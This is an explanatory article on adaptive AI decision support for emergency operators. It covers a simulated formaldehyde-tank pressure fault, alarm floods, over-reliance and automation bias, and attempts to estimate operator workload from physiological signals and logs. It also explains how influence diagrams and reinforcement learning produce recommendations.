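# Adaptive AI decision support for operators in emergencies: how it works, what it improves and how over-reliance arises

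## What operators do in an emergency and where decision support comes in

Decision support is software that diagnoses, warns or recommends while a person, the operator, makes the decision. In an emergency, the operator may be a control-room worker at a chemical plant, a pilot or a call-taker on an emergency line. They often have only minutes to work out what has gone wrong and respond. Adaptive decision support changes its guidance as the emergency develops and, in some designs, as the operator's condition changes. It is meant to help operators make faster and better decisions under pressure, but the main worry is that they will follow it when it is wrong.

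### A tank losing pressure

At a plant that makes formaldehyde, a pump draws methanol out of a tank while a controller feeds nitrogen in to hold the pressure at about one atmosphere. If the controller fails, the nitrogen stops but the pump keeps running, so the pressure drops. If it drops far enough, the tank can implode. Air can also leak in and form a flammable mixture. *Enhancing Control Room Operator Decision Making* (Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues, 2024) used this fault in a simulated plant to test a decision aid, and *Comparing Two Control Room Intervention Procedure Formats* (Amazu, Demichela and colleagues, 2023) reproduced the written procedure for it.

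The operator first has to detect the problem. A low-pressure alarm goes off, and the operator checks the pressure graph against the normal value. To diagnose the cause, the operator then checks the nitrogen flow, which is normally 4 cubic metres an hour. A reading below 3.5 or above 4.5 suggests a problem with the nitrogen supply. The operator must then choose between working the nitrogen valve by hand and switching to a backup supply. Under the procedure, the operator starts by switching the valve to manual, setting it between 5.2 and 5.5, and watching the pressure for two minutes.

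If the pressure rises, the operator waits for the alarm to clear. If it doesn't, the operator switches to the backup nitrogen and checks the pressure again. If the pressure is below 0.988 atmospheres, the operator also opens a different screen, finds the pump, switches that to manual too, and lowers its power from the normal 0.85 kilowatts to no less than 0.5 so that methanol leaves the tank more slowly. The operator then watches for another minute.

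Detecting, diagnosing, choosing and acting don't happen in strict sequence here, because turning the valve is both a remedy and a test. If two minutes of extra nitrogen make no difference, the controller was probably not at fault and the nitrogen source itself may have failed. Failure of the source is a second fault in the same simulator, and it is harder to handle because the backup system starts slowly and the operator has already spent two minutes on the wrong remedy.

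### Alarms, procedures and the clock

An operator can manage all this when one alarm is sounding. But the simulated plant has 80 alarms, plus nuisance alarms unrelated to the problem, and a single fault can trigger many of them as its effects spread. An alarm flood occurs when more alarms sound in a short time than an operator can deal with. According to Human Factors 101's *Alarm management*, the industry guide EEMUA 191 sets a benchmark of fewer than ten alarms in the first ten minutes after a major upset.

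The Texaco refinery at Milford Haven in Wales missed that benchmark by a factor of about 25. Its operators received 275 alarms in the eleven minutes before an explosion there in July 1994, according to exida's *Delivering situation awareness during an alarm flood*. These included the high-level alarm on the flare system, which they missed. About 20 tonnes of flammable hydrocarbons escaped from a pipe in that system, and 26 people were injured, according to IChemE's *ISC Safety Lore*. Fewer alarms alone might not have prevented the accident. *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, a summary by Britain's workplace-safety regulator, HSE, lists failings that include a control valve that was shut while the control system showed it as open, and screens that gave no overview of the process.

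Schliemann-Haug (2024), in *Alarm Management in the Maritime Industry*, collected the experiences of 65 watchkeepers on 15 ships for the classification society Lloyd's Register. The study's foreword attributes alarm overload to the accumulation of many individual alarm requirements in one ship. Each alarm may be reasonable on its own, but together they divide the operator's attention. When Amazu and colleagues tracked the gaze of eight people during an alarm flood in the simulated plant, both the group with paper procedures and the group with on-screen ones looked longer at the alarm display than at the procedure that might have helped them. The sample is very small, but the result is plausible.

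A flood raises workload, the share of a person's mental capacity that the task takes up. It also damages situation awareness, which is knowing what is happening, what it means and what is likely to happen next. For the tank, this means knowing that the nitrogen has stopped, that this is why the pressure is falling, and that the tank will be in danger within minutes.

Operators are supposed to follow written procedures in an emergency, but first they have to find the right one in a book with a separate entry for each alarm. Mietkiewicz and colleagues link procedures that were outdated, too long or badly laid out to disasters such as the Piper Alpha platform explosion. Procedures can also be incomplete. In the low-pressure procedure, an operator who finds the pressure low but the nitrogen flow normal goes back to step one, and repeats the same steps for as long as the flow stays normal. The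 psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) described the general problem in *Ironies of Automation*. She argued that procedures cannot cover every possibility, so plants train operators to follow instructions and then rely on them to think for themselves when the instructions don't cover the situation.

Operators also work under time pressure. HSE's *Why is alarm management an issue?* recommends that designers set alarm levels so that operators have time to carry out a defined response before things get worse. But operators also need time to understand the situation. Bainbridge noted that those who control a process by hand may come in a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what it is doing. An operator who has to take over suddenly doesn't have that preparation time.

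She thought only a reliable automatic response could handle failures that unfold within seconds. Decision support is suited to slower failures, where a person has some time to think but not much.

### Four stages where a machine can help

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000), the standard framework, divides the work into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A designer can automate each stage a little, a lot or not at all.

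Sensors, alarms and a display that highlights the falling pressure belong to the first stage. The second stage, analysis, covers diagnosis and prediction. An aid at this stage might identify a failed controller or, like the one Mietkiewicz and colleagues built, forecast the tank's pressure over the next ten minutes. Software that alerts an emergency call-taker to a probable cardiac arrest, based on the caller's words, also belongs here. At the third stage, the aid recommends an action, such as setting the valve to 5.3 or, in a cockpit, climbing immediately. At the fourth, the machine turns the valve itself. Decision support mostly stops before the fourth stage, although some designs offer to carry out an action once the operator approves it.

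The stages matter because mistakes at each of them look different to the operator. If a shut valve shows as open, that is an acquisition error, and it affects every later stage, including the operator's own reasoning. If a diagnosis is wrong, the operator can still compare it with the flow meter before deciding what to do. A bare recommendation such as "Set the valve to 5.3" is harder to check because it comes without a reason, and an operator in a hurry may not look for one.

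Jamieson and Skraaning, drawing on twenty years of studies in realistic process-control simulators, found that human-factors models had been of little use in predicting performance there, and they object to basing design advice mainly on models of types and levels of automation. That is a good reason to use the four stages to describe an aid rather than to predict whether it will work.

### Support that changes, and the adaptive loop

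A printed procedure is fixed support. Its text is the same whether the pressure is 0.99 atmospheres or 0.90, and whether the reader is calm or frantic. Adaptable support has settings that the operator changes, such as a filter to hide low-priority alarms. However, the operator has the least time to find the switch when the filter would help most. Adaptive support changes its own content, form or authority as conditions change, so the operator doesn't have to adjust it.

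A fully adaptive aid for the tank would work in a loop. It would estimate the operator's state, meaning momentary workload, stress, attention or likelihood of failing, from evidence such as mouse clicks, eye movements or heart rate. It would also estimate which part has failed and how much time is left. It would then select the help. An operator already adjusting the right valve might get nothing new, while one searching through screens might get a single next step in large type. Finally, the aid would observe what the operator did and how the pressure changed, and repeat the loop with the new information.

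Many aids complete only part of this loop. The one in the formaldehyde simulator updated its advice as the plant changed but did not adjust it for the operator. In *Analyzing State of Operators and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support*, Abbas, Amazu and colleagues (2024) proposed adding a statistical model that would use logs of the process, the alarms and the operator's actions to predict whether the operator would cope. Depending on the prediction, the system would suggest either making the adjustment by hand or letting the machine automate part of the recovery. It could also compare the operator's actions with an expert standard and prompt the operator when they differed.

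There is some evidence that operators' behaviour gives useful warning of failure. *Managing the unexpected* (2025) reports that certain measures of what operators did in a simulated formaldehyde plant helped predict how well they responded to alarms. But predicting that someone will fail doesn't show what help would prevent it. The extension that Abbas and colleagues propose also has a drawback, because it gives an operator who is about to be overwhelmed one more decision to make, which is whether to hand over control.

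### Trust, reliance and their failures

The last step in the loop depends on whether the operator follows the advice. Researchers describe this with several similar-sounding terms that have different meanings.

| Term | Meaning | In the tank emergency |
|---|---|---|
| Trust | An attitude: the expectation that the aid will be right or useful | The operator expects the aid's diagnosis of a failed controller to be correct |
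| Reliance | Behaviour: acting on the aid's output | The operator sets the nitrogen valve to the recommended value |
| Over-reliance | Following advice that is wrong | The nitrogen source has failed, but the operator keeps adjusting the valve because the aid recommends it |
| Under-reliance | Rejecting advice that is right | The aid correctly recommends the backup nitrogen, and the operator ignores it |
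| Automation bias | The tendency to favour an automated aid's output over other available evidence | The aid shows "pressure normal", the graph shows a fall, and the operator goes with the aid |
| Commission error | Doing something wrong because the aid advised it | On the aid's advice, the operator cuts the nitrogen when the tank needs more |
| Omission error | Failing to act because the aid gave no warning | The pressure sinks on the graph, no warning appears, and the operator does nothing |
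| Complacency | Checking an automated system too rarely because it is usually right | After months of good advice, the operator hardly glances at the pressure graph |

An operator can rely on an aid without trusting it. They may doubt its advice but follow it anyway because checking would take two minutes and the tank needs action sooner. Over-reliance occurs only when the advice is wrong, whereas automation bias is a habit in how an operator weighs evidence, and it does no visible harm when the aid is right. If a faulty sensor misleads both the aid and an operator who checks every instrument, and the operator follows the wrong advice, they have over-relied as the table defines it but have not shown automation bias.

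Usage in the literature is looser than this. In *Humans and Automation* (1997), Parasuraman and Riley call over-reliance "misuse" and count monitoring failures as part of it, so their term also covers complacency.

### Bainbridge's ironies

Bainbridge's 1983 argument about automation in general explains why the operator in front of the tank may be badly prepared. Designers automate the work they know how to automate and leave the rest, which tends to be the abnormal cases, to the operator. An automatic controller normally holds the tank's pressure, so the operator takes over the valve only when the controller can't.

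By then the operator is out of practice. Bainbridge pointed to studies in which experienced operators brought a process smoothly to a new level with very few actions, while inexperienced ones made it swing around the target. She argued that a formerly skilled operator who has spent a long time only watching may now be an inexperienced one. At the nitrogen valve, such an operator could overshoot, and too much pressure can burst the tank. Knowledge fades as manual skill does, because people recall best what they use often.

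Bainbridge cited research on vigilance to argue that even highly motivated people cannot keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. Alarms can take over the monitoring, but then somebody has to notice when the alarms stop working. And if a plant uses a computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, the operator is poorly placed to judge them. The design standard in *Automation*, from the US aviation regulator, the FAA, therefore requires that users have an active role with meaningful tasks, whatever the level of automation.

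The 1983 paper is five pages of reasoning based on other people's findings, and its argument applies most strongly where emergencies are rare, as Bainbridge acknowledged. Operators who deal with alarms all day get plenty of practice, so the most successful systems, which rarely need a person, may require the most spending on training. By 2013, when *Human automation interaction research* by Hancock, Jagacinski and colleagues gave a short history of the field, adaptive automation and the classification of operators' states had become research topics of their own. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) still takes Bainbridge as its starting point.

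Bainbridge also doubted that decision support would solve the problem by leaving the decisions to a person. She wrote that people who follow advice react more slowly and less fluently than people who can work out the sequence for themselves, and that they get no practice in thinking. If they only carry out instructions, the computer could do so itself. She also described a 1980 study by Ephrath in which performance got worse with a computer's help, because the operators still made the decisions and had to check the computer as well.

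## Estimating the operator's state from body signals and behaviour

If checking a computer's advice takes effort, as it did in Ephrath's study, the timing of advice should depend on whether the operator is already overloaded. But no instrument measures overload directly, and the body signals and behaviour used to estimate it also change for other reasons.

### What each signal measures

| Signal | What it measures | What else changes it |
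|---|---|---|
| Heart rate | Beats per minute, which tend to rise as the body prepares for a threat | Exertion, posture, the forces in a turning aircraft |
| Skin conductance | How well the skin conducts electricity, which depends on sweat | Heat, humidity, a loose sensor |
| Pupil size | The width of the pupil, which grows with mental effort and emotion | Light, including the brightness of the screen |
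| Eye movements | Fixations, when the eyes rest on a point, and saccades, the jumps between them | The layout of the display and how well the operator knows it |
| EEG | Tiny voltages on the scalp that come from brain activity | Blinks, muscle tension, electrical interference |
| Logs | Clicks, opened screens, alarm responses and control changes | The fault itself, the interface, personal habits |

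Even a clean recording can have several explanations. Abbas and colleagues put eye trackers and smartwatches on people running the simulated formaldehyde plant, and they note that a long fixation may reflect deep processing, interest or confusion. An aid should probably help a confused operator and leave an absorbed one alone, but the eye tracker may give the same reading for both.

### Telling startle from surprise

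An unexpected event can startle a pilot, surprise them or do both. Startle is a reflex response to something sudden and intense, such as a bang. According to *A narrative review of the interconnection between pilot acute stress*, facial muscles react about 14 milliseconds after the event. Simple movements are impaired for about three seconds and complex ones for up to ten, and thinking can be impaired for 30 to 60 seconds. Surprise comes from a mismatch between what people expect and what they perceive, so the absence of an expected event can cause it. Distinguishing the two might help an adaptive aid respond appropriately, because a startled pilot may only need a few quiet seconds while a surprised one needs an explanation.

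Sharma, Duchevet and colleagues (2025) tried to tell startle from surprise in *Distinguishing Startle from Surprise Events Based on Physiological Signals*. They used recordings of 34 people with no flight experience, who spent seven minutes on a computer task that imitates flight-deck work. The participants watched gauges, tracked a target and answered radio calls. After five minutes, half heard a 100-decibel noise. For the other half, the display switched to reverse video and stayed that way. Sensors recorded the heart's electrical activity, the pulse at the ear, skin conductance and breathing.

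The noise and the altered display supplied the labels, the correct answers a classifier learns from. Labels are harder to get for workload. Researchers can ask people how loaded they feel, but asking during the task interrupts it, people remember poorly afterwards, and they use rating scales differently. Many studies therefore base the label on the task, so everyone in the difficult scenario counts as highly loaded, including anyone who found it easy.

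Resting values also differ from person to person, so a heart rate of 85 means little without a baseline. Sharma and colleagues took the baseline from the signal before the event and treated it as a third state for the classifier to recognise. Abbas and colleagues divided each eye measure during an alarm by the same person's value before the first critical alarm. A pupil that widened from 3.0 to 3.6 millimetres would give a ratio of 1.2. If the operator was already anxious before the alarm, the baseline would be high, so the ratio would understate the change.

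Sharma and colleagues also had to choose how much signal to analyse at once, and tried windows of 3, 5, 7 and 10 seconds. Longer windows average out more noise and catch slower responses, but they delay the result. Windows of 5 or 7 seconds separated surprise from the baseline better than 3 seconds did, which makes sense if surprise takes longer to develop. After filtering out electrical noise, the researchers reduced each window to five features: the signal's mean, standard deviation, minimum, maximum and number of peaks above the mean.

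They then trained three standard types of classifier and compared two ways of combining the signals. Early fusion feeds all the features into a single classifier, while late fusion uses a separate classifier for each signal and takes the majority answer. Late fusion did best at telling startle from surprise, with a mean accuracy of 85.7%, against 50% for guessing. With the baseline as a third state, the best accuracy was 74.9%, against 33.3% for guessing.

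These results rest on very few people. There were 17 samples of each of the two states, and the researchers kept a fifth of the 34, about seven, for testing. Six right out of seven is 85.7%, so in any one split one more mistake would lower the accuracy to 71%. The researchers also tried three classifiers, four window lengths and six ways of using the signals (four alone and two combined), which makes 72 combinations. The best of 72 results on such a small test set is bound to be partly luck.

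It is also unclear what the classifier learned. One group heard a bang and the other had to work with a strange screen for two minutes, so the classifier may have learned to tell these two events apart. In a real emergency, a loud noise and confusion often occur together. The direction of a response can also vary. Sharma and colleagues cite evidence that surprise slows the heart, whereas the review lists a faster heart rate when the threat persists.

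Late fusion is not clearly better than early fusion. In *Cross-Subject Startle Detection for Pilots on the Flight Deck Using Physiological Signals*, Basavaraju, Jungbluth and colleagues (2024) found that early fusion detected startle significantly better in 18 people.

### Accuracy on new people

A control room can't collect hours of labelled emergency data from every new operator, so ideally a classifier would work on people who were not in its training data. Many published accuracy figures don't measure this, because researchers often cut recordings into short windows and split them at random between a training set and a test set. *Single-Channel EEG-Based Cognitive Load Assessment in Online Learning* (2026) explains that this makes accuracy look too high because windows from the same person end up in both sets, so a classifier can rely on quirks of that person's signal instead of learning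 what workload looks like in general.

*Human-Centered Non-Intrusive Driver State Modeling Using Personalized Physiological Signals* (Puertas-Ramirez, Fernandez-Matellan and colleagues, 2026) reports a study of four men who wore wristbands while supervising a partly automated car on public highways. Personal models sorted the drivers' awareness into four levels with an average accuracy of 92.68%, while models trained on several drivers reached 54%. Drivers surely differ, but the size of that gap is doubtful because of how the recordings were divided. Each window lasted 30 seconds and a new one began every 3 seconds, so neighbouring windows shared 27 seconds of recording. The researchers then split the windows at random between training and testing, so many test windows were near copies of training windows.

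Khan, Asadi and colleagues (2026), in *A comparative and critical study of EEGNet for fNIRS-driven cognitive load classification*, tested the effect of overlapping windows. They used near-infrared light to measure blood oxygen at the front of the brain in 38 people, who drove a simulator while doing a memory task. When the data were split randomly, overlapping windows gave the highest accuracies. When the model was tested on people whose data it had not been trained on, overlapping windows gave lower accuracy than separate ones, and the highest accuracy with any method was 56.11%.

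The most relevant test for emergency work is *ProtoGIB-Workload* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which recorded EEG from eight air traffic controllers in five simulated scenarios ranging from rest to emergency handling. Given earlier data from the same controller, the model identified the scenario correctly 81.94% of the time. For a controller it had no data on, it was right 29.28% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The twelve other methods tested did even worse.

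Part of the problem is that holding out one controller leaves only seven to train the model on. On a public dataset of 48 people, the same model reached 80.82% on new people, but it only had to distinguish resting from multitasking. That is much easier than distinguishing a busy operator from an overloaded one, which is what an aid needs to do.

Zhang and colleagues cite research that helps to explain the drop. The patterns of connections between brain regions are often more alike in one person doing different tasks than in two people doing the same task. For now, an aid that estimates workload from EEG probably needs to be calibrated for each operator. A plant could do this during simulator training, although a simulated emergency may not produce the same signals as a real one.

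### Live-flight trials with commercial pilots

Methods that detect mistakes from body signals in a laboratory could fail in an aircraft because of vibration, movement and electrical interference. McGuire and Moshfeghi (2025), in *On Error Classification from Physiological Signals within Airborne Environment*, tested this with nine commercial pilots in a small twin-engined aircraft. Each participant used a tablet to follow the positions of convoys from audio updates, classify targets on the ground and acknowledge warnings within five seconds. They did this first in a laboratory, then, with another pilot flying, in level flight and in three-minute spirals at twice normal gravity. The tablet logged every mistake, and the classifiers had to use the body signals to distinguish one-second windows with a mistake from those without one.

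EEG was nearly as accurate in the air (87.83%) as in the laboratory (89.23%), and only about two percentage points less accurate in the spirals than in level flight. For pilots whose data had not been used to train the classifier, its accuracy in the air was still 86.80%. Eye tracking was 82.50% accurate, but this figure comes from only four pilots. The heart signal was 51.50% accurate, where guessing would give 50%. McGuire and Moshfeghi suspect that the physical demands of flight masked any heart response to mistakes. Operators in a control room mostly sit still, so heart rate may be more useful there.

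EEG carried over to new pilots but failed badly with new air traffic controllers, most likely because the two studies measured different things. The pilot study detected mistakes, which produce a distinct brain response within about half a second, and that response may be similar in most people. The controller study measured workload, which rises and falls gradually and shows up differently from person to person. Startle is also sudden, and Basavaraju and colleagues found no significant difference between models tested on familiar people and on new ones. However, their study had 18 people, so it could easily have missed a moderate difference.

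The flight trials were limited because the participants weren't flying and every pilot went through the three conditions in the same order, so practice and fatigue could have affected the comparison. Mistakes also tended to coincide with something on the tablet, such as a target leaving the screen, and the EEG may partly have registered that event. The most important limit for decision support is that this method detects a mistake after the pilot has made it. An aid could use it to prompt the pilot to check again, but the method gives no warning that the pilot is about to be overwhelmed.

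### Estimating the state without body sensors

Plants are unlikely to have operators wear electrodes on every shift, and *Managing the unexpected* cites the intrusiveness of such devices as a reason to look for alternatives. Control systems already log alarms, acknowledgements, opened screens and changes to the controls. These logs could be used instead if they contain enough information to predict failure.

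Abbas and colleagues used a hidden Markov model for this, as part of the extension they proposed to the formaldehyde plant's decision aid. Such a model assumes that there is always some underlying state that nobody can observe, and that each state makes certain observations more likely. It has two main sets of probabilities:

- Transition probabilities, P(q_t | q_{t−1}), give the chance of being in hidden state q_t now, given the state one step earlier.
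- Emission probabilities, P(x_t | q_t), give the chance of the observation x_t, here a set of log entries, given the hidden state.

The model uses these to calculate P(q_t | x_1, …, x_{t−1}), the probability of each state at the next step given everything in the log so far.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose an operator is either coping or failing, and the chance of failing, estimated from the log so far, is 20%. A coping operator has a 10% chance of starting to fail in the next step, and a failing one never recovers. The predicted chance of failing is then 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 1, or 28%. The operator then opens four screens without touching a control. If failing operators do that 60% of the time and coping ones 20% of the time, the chance of failing becomes (0.28 × 0.6) ÷ (0.28 × 0.6 + 0.72 × 0.2), or about 54%.

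The real model had three hidden states and used the plant's readings, its alarms and the operator's actions as inputs. In the alarm-flood scenario, it identified the failure-related state with 95.8% accuracy, and Abbas and colleagues report that the prediction came well before the failure. But they don't describe testing the model on people outside the training data, so the figure may mostly reflect how well it fitted the runs it was trained on.

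It's also debatable whether this is a model of the operator at all. Reactor overheating counted as one type of failure, and the inputs included the reactor's cooling settings, so the model could have scored well from the state of the plant alone. Abbas and colleagues acknowledge that they have not yet connected the predicted failures to workload or situation awareness. The model settings they list also suggest a left-to-right model, in which the state can advance towards failure but never go back. An adaptive aid needs to detect recovery as well so that it can stop helping at the right time.

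*Managing the unexpected* properly separates training data from test data. The researchers analysed 87 people, mostly chemical engineering students, who each dealt with three faults in the same simulated plant. A Bayesian network, which represents how variables depend on one another as linked probabilities, classified runs as successes or failures with 89.5% accuracy. Its predictions of failure were correct 83.8% of the time, and it identified 77.8% of the failures.

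The number of alarms was the most informative variable, followed by which fault the operator faced. Acknowledged alarms and opened screens added a little information, but how quickly the operator first reacted added none.

Much of that accuracy could come from knowing only which fault the operator faced. The network's estimates, averaged over the four groups in the experiment, put the success rate at about 99% for the easiest fault, 83% for the middle one and 35% for the alarm flood. Predicting failure in every alarm flood and success otherwise would therefore be right about 82% of the time, and the rest of the log data added roughly seven percentage points.

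Several inputs, such as the total number of alarms, also cover the whole run. The network therefore classified runs that had already finished, whereas an aid would have to make its prediction partway through a run, from incomplete data. *Managing the unexpected* cites earlier work by Braarud and colleagues, who classified workload itself from speech, alarms and system use in a realistic control-room simulator. They reached 61% accuracy, or 72% on average with models for individual operators. These figures are probably a fairer guide to how well an operator's mental state can be estimated from logs.

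### Why rare states produce false alerts

Most of these experiments include far more mistakes and failures than a normal shift. In the flight trials, mistakes made up half of the classifier's examples. In *Managing the unexpected*, about 28% of the test runs were failures. An operator on an ordinary shift might be overloaded 2% of the time or less, so a larger share of alerts would be false even if the classifier's error rates stayed the same.

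A detector with 85% sensitivity and 85% specificity catches 85% of overloaded moments and stays silent in 85% of the others. EEG did roughly this well in flight. Suppose such a detector checks 10,000 one-second windows, a little under three hours of work, and the operator is overloaded in 2% of them.

| | Overloaded | Not overloaded | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 170 | 1,470 | 1,640 |
| No alert | 30 | 8,330 | 8,360 |
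| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

Only 170 of the 1,640 alerts are right, which is 10.4%. As a formula, with p as the share of time the operator is overloaded:

share of alerts that are right = (sensitivity × p) ÷ (sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p))

Here, the share of alerts that are correct is 0.017 ÷ (0.017 + 0.147), or about 10%. The detector is still 85% accurate, but accuracy is a poor guide when the state is rare. Because the state is present only 2% of the time, a detector that never gave an alert would be 98% accurate.

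The Bayesian network from *Managing the unexpected* would also predict failure less reliably if failures were rarer. Its predictions of failure were right 83.8% of the time when 28% of runs failed. If only 2% failed and nothing else changed, they would be right about 21% of the time.

This nearly rules out using the detector as an automatic trigger. If the aid changed the display at every alert, it would make about 530 wrong changes an hour, or one every seven seconds, which could itself overload the operator. For half of its alerts to be correct, the detector would need a specificity of about 98.3%, and for nine in ten it would need 99.8%. None of the detectors here has come near that on new people.

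A designer could reduce false alerts by requiring two signals to agree before the aid acts. If two 85% detectors made mistakes independently, their joint alerts would be right about 40% of the time, although they would catch only 72% of overloaded moments. But the mistakes wouldn't be independent, because a hot room or a brisk walk affects both heart rate and skin conductance. Waiting for several alerts in a row has the same problem, since the cause of a false alert is usually still present a second later.

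Switching the detector on only when there is already a reason to worry would help more. If operators are overloaded 30% of the time after a critical alarm, the same 85% detector is right in 71% of its alerts during that period. The consequences of a false alert matter too. Fairly frequent errors are acceptable if the aid only highlights the pressure graph, but not if it takes over the nitrogen valve.

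### Missing data, consent and surveillance

Sensors also fail, and some never work for certain people. Five of the nine pilots in the flight trials gave no eye-tracking data because they needed prescription eyewear to fly. Software can fill in very short gaps, as McGuire and Moshfeghi did for pupil readings missing for less than a fifth of a second. It can't reconstruct half a minute of data lost after an operator knocks a sensor loose, and in an emergency that may be the data that matters most.

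Late fusion handles a lost sensor fairly well because it can still combine the outputs of the remaining classifiers, whereas early fusion is left with missing features. Bayesian networks can also work from incomplete data. But someone has to decide how to record missing values, and it's easy to get wrong. *Managing the unexpected* filled in six missing accuracy scores with zeros. It measured accuracy as the squared difference between the operator's setting and the recommended one, so zero meant a perfect score. Six values won't have changed the study's conclusions, but a live aid that treated missing sensor data as perfect performance would withdraw its help at the wrong moment.

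Consent is straightforward in a laboratory. Puertas-Ramirez and colleagues, for example, obtained informed consent from all four drivers and followed EU data-protection law. An employee is less free to refuse a wristband handed out by a manager. Removing the operator's name from an EEG recording may not make it anonymous if brain patterns can identify a person. Logs need no wristband and reveal less about the body, but an employer could start analysing them without the operators noticing.

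Abbas and colleagues suggest that a decision aid could advise the supervisor, which would spare the operator the extra workload, but they warn that disclosing the operator's state raises ethical questions. False alerts make those questions more pressing, because a supervisor who read every alert from the 85% detector as a sign that an operator couldn't cope would be wrong about nine times out of ten.

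## Diagnosing the emergency and producing a recommendation

An aid that assesses its operator accurately can still give bad advice if it misdiagnoses the plant. In the formaldehyde simulator, the diagnosis comes from a dynamic influence diagram, a network of causes and effects and their probabilities that also includes the operator's choices and how bad each outcome would be. Mietkiewicz and colleagues built it mainly from the physics of the tank rather than from records of past faults, which makes sense because serious faults are rare.

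### What the diagram contains

A chance node represents something uncertain, such as the tank pressure or whether the controller has failed. A decision node represents a choice, such as turning automatic control on or off, picking a set point for the nitrogen flow, or switching between the primary and backup supply. A utility node represents the value of an outcome. Mietkiewicz and colleagues suggest a cost of about $1 million for a tank explosion.

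Arrows show which nodes affect which others, and each chance node has a table of probabilities for every combination of its causes. The pressure table comes from the gas law. With M kilograms of nitrogen in V cubic metres of gas space at 298 kelvin, the pressure in pascals is:

P = (M × 8,314 × 298) ÷ (28 × V)

If the pump draws off enough methanol to enlarge the gas space by 5% and no nitrogen comes in, the pressure falls from 101,325 pascals (one atmosphere) to about 96,500. This takes the tank from the diagram's safe range, 101,200 to 102,600 pascals, to below 96,800, where the diagram treats an accident as certain.

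The diagram divides pressure into bands like these to limit the number of entries in its tables. To fill the pressure table, the researchers took 25 values from each band of gas mass and gas volume, applied the formula and counted how often the result fell in each pressure band. Narrower bands would give more exact forecasts. But halving the width of the mass, volume and pressure bands would make this one table eight times as large, and the aid has to finish its calculation while the operator waits.

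### Finding the fault

The software detects a fault from readings that don't belong together. Automatic control normally keeps the nitrogen flow steady, so "automatic control on" and "flow low" should rarely occur at the same time. The measure of conflict between pieces of evidence e₁, e₂ and so on is:

conflict = log [ P(e₁) × P(e₂) × … ÷ P(e₁, e₂, …) ]

The top of the fraction is the probability of seeing all the evidence together if the pieces were unrelated. The bottom is the probability of that combination according to the diagram. If the result is above zero, the combination is less likely than it would be if the pieces were unrelated, and the software flags it.

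Suppose, with invented numbers, that automatic control is on 90% of the time, the flow is low 10% of the time, and the two coincide 1% of the time. The fraction is then 0.09 ÷ 0.01, or 9, and its natural logarithm is 2.2. The software then adds a possible fault to the evidence to see whether the conflict disappears. If the controller fails 1% of the time, and its failure coincides with both low flow and automatic control 0.9% of the time, the fraction becomes 0.0009 ÷ 0.009, or 0.1. Its logarithm is −2.3, so a failed controller explains the readings.

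A failed nitrogen supply can cause the same symptoms as a failed controller. In the example Mietkiewicz and colleagues describe, the supply has failed, but the aid first diagnoses a failed controller. It checks again after ten seconds, finds that the flow still doesn't match the set point, and changes the diagnosis to a failed supply. It then recommends switching to the backup and reducing the pump power during the two minutes the switch takes.

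This is still much quicker than the two-minute wait in the written procedure, but the aid gives wrong advice for a few seconds as part of its normal operation. The new conflict is between the set point and the flow, so the correction also seems to depend on the operator trying the first remedy.

### Choosing between actions

Once the diagram has a probability for each fault, it can compare the available actions by their expected utility, which is the average value of an action weighted by how likely each fault is:

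EU(a) = Σₕ U(a, h) × P(h | evidence)

Here a is an action, h is a possible fault, U(a, h) is the value of taking action a if the fault is h, and P(h | evidence) is the probability of that fault given the readings. The aid recommends the action with the highest total.

Take two faults and two actions, with invented utilities:

| Action | Controller failed | Supply failed |
|---|---|---|
| Adjust the valve by hand | 100 | −50 |
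| Switch to the backup supply | 30 | 90 |

Adjusting the valve is the best response to a failed controller, but it wastes time if there is no nitrogen to let in. Switching to the backup works reasonably well in both cases. If the probability of a failed controller is 0.7 and that of a failed supply is 0.3:

- Adjust the valve: 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × (−50) = 55
- Switch to the backup: 0.7 × 30 + 0.3 × 90 = 48

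At a 0.7 probability of a failed controller, the aid recommends adjusting the valve. If the two faults are equally likely, the totals are 25 and 60, and it recommends the backup. The recommendation changes when the probability of a failed controller drops below two thirds, so the decision at 0.7 is close, but an operator who sees only "adjust the valve" can't tell that.

The recommendation depends as much on the utilities as on the probabilities. If an engineer had valued a wasted attempt at the valve at −75 instead of −50, the valve would have scored 47.5 and the aid would have recommended the backup from the start. Nobody can measure such a number precisely, so the advice depends partly on a judgement made long before the emergency.

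New evidence changes the probabilities. Suppose the operator opens the valve by hand and the flow doesn't rise. If that would happen 10% of the time with a failed controller and 95% of the time with a failed supply, the probability of a failed controller falls from 0.7 to:

(0.7 × 0.1) ÷ (0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.95) ≈ 0.20

The valve now scores about −20 and the backup about 78. A close call has become an easy one.

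The real diagram also forecasts the next ten minutes. It is "dynamic" because it contains a copy of the network for each minute, and the pressure forecast for one minute feeds into the next. This lets the aid warn of an accident several minutes away and choose an action that prevents it. But the forecast assumes that the operator will make the right decision at every later step, which is optimistic during an alarm flood. The hidden Markov model that Abbas and colleagues proposed for predicting operator failure might eventually provide a more realistic assumption.

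### An exact value for the valve

Because the diagram works in bands, its advice for a failed controller is to set the nitrogen flow somewhere between 4 and 7 cubic metres an hour. This is a wide range, and an operator under pressure would probably prefer a single number. A reinforcement-learning agent supplies one. Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error, with a score, called the reward, after each action. In this system the reward is:

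reward = −( |y₁ − target₁| + |y₂ − target₂| + … )

Each y is a reading from the plant. If pressure were the only reading and stood at 0.97 atmospheres against a target of 1.00, the reward would be −0.03. The agent does best by bringing every reading back to its target. It also has to think ahead, since a large burst of nitrogen might correct the pressure now and overshoot a minute later. It therefore learns Q(s, a), the total reward it can expect after taking action a in situation s:

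Q(s, a) = E[ r + γ × max Q(s′, a′) ]

In this equation, r is the immediate reward, s′ is the next situation, and a′ is the next action. The factor γ, usually a little below 1, makes later rewards count for less. Learned estimates of Q tend to be too high, so TD3, the method used here, trains two estimates and uses the lower one.

Abbas and colleagues describe a system with a separate agent for each kind of abnormality. The influence diagram detects the problem and activates the right agent, so each agent has to learn only a small part of the plant's behaviour.

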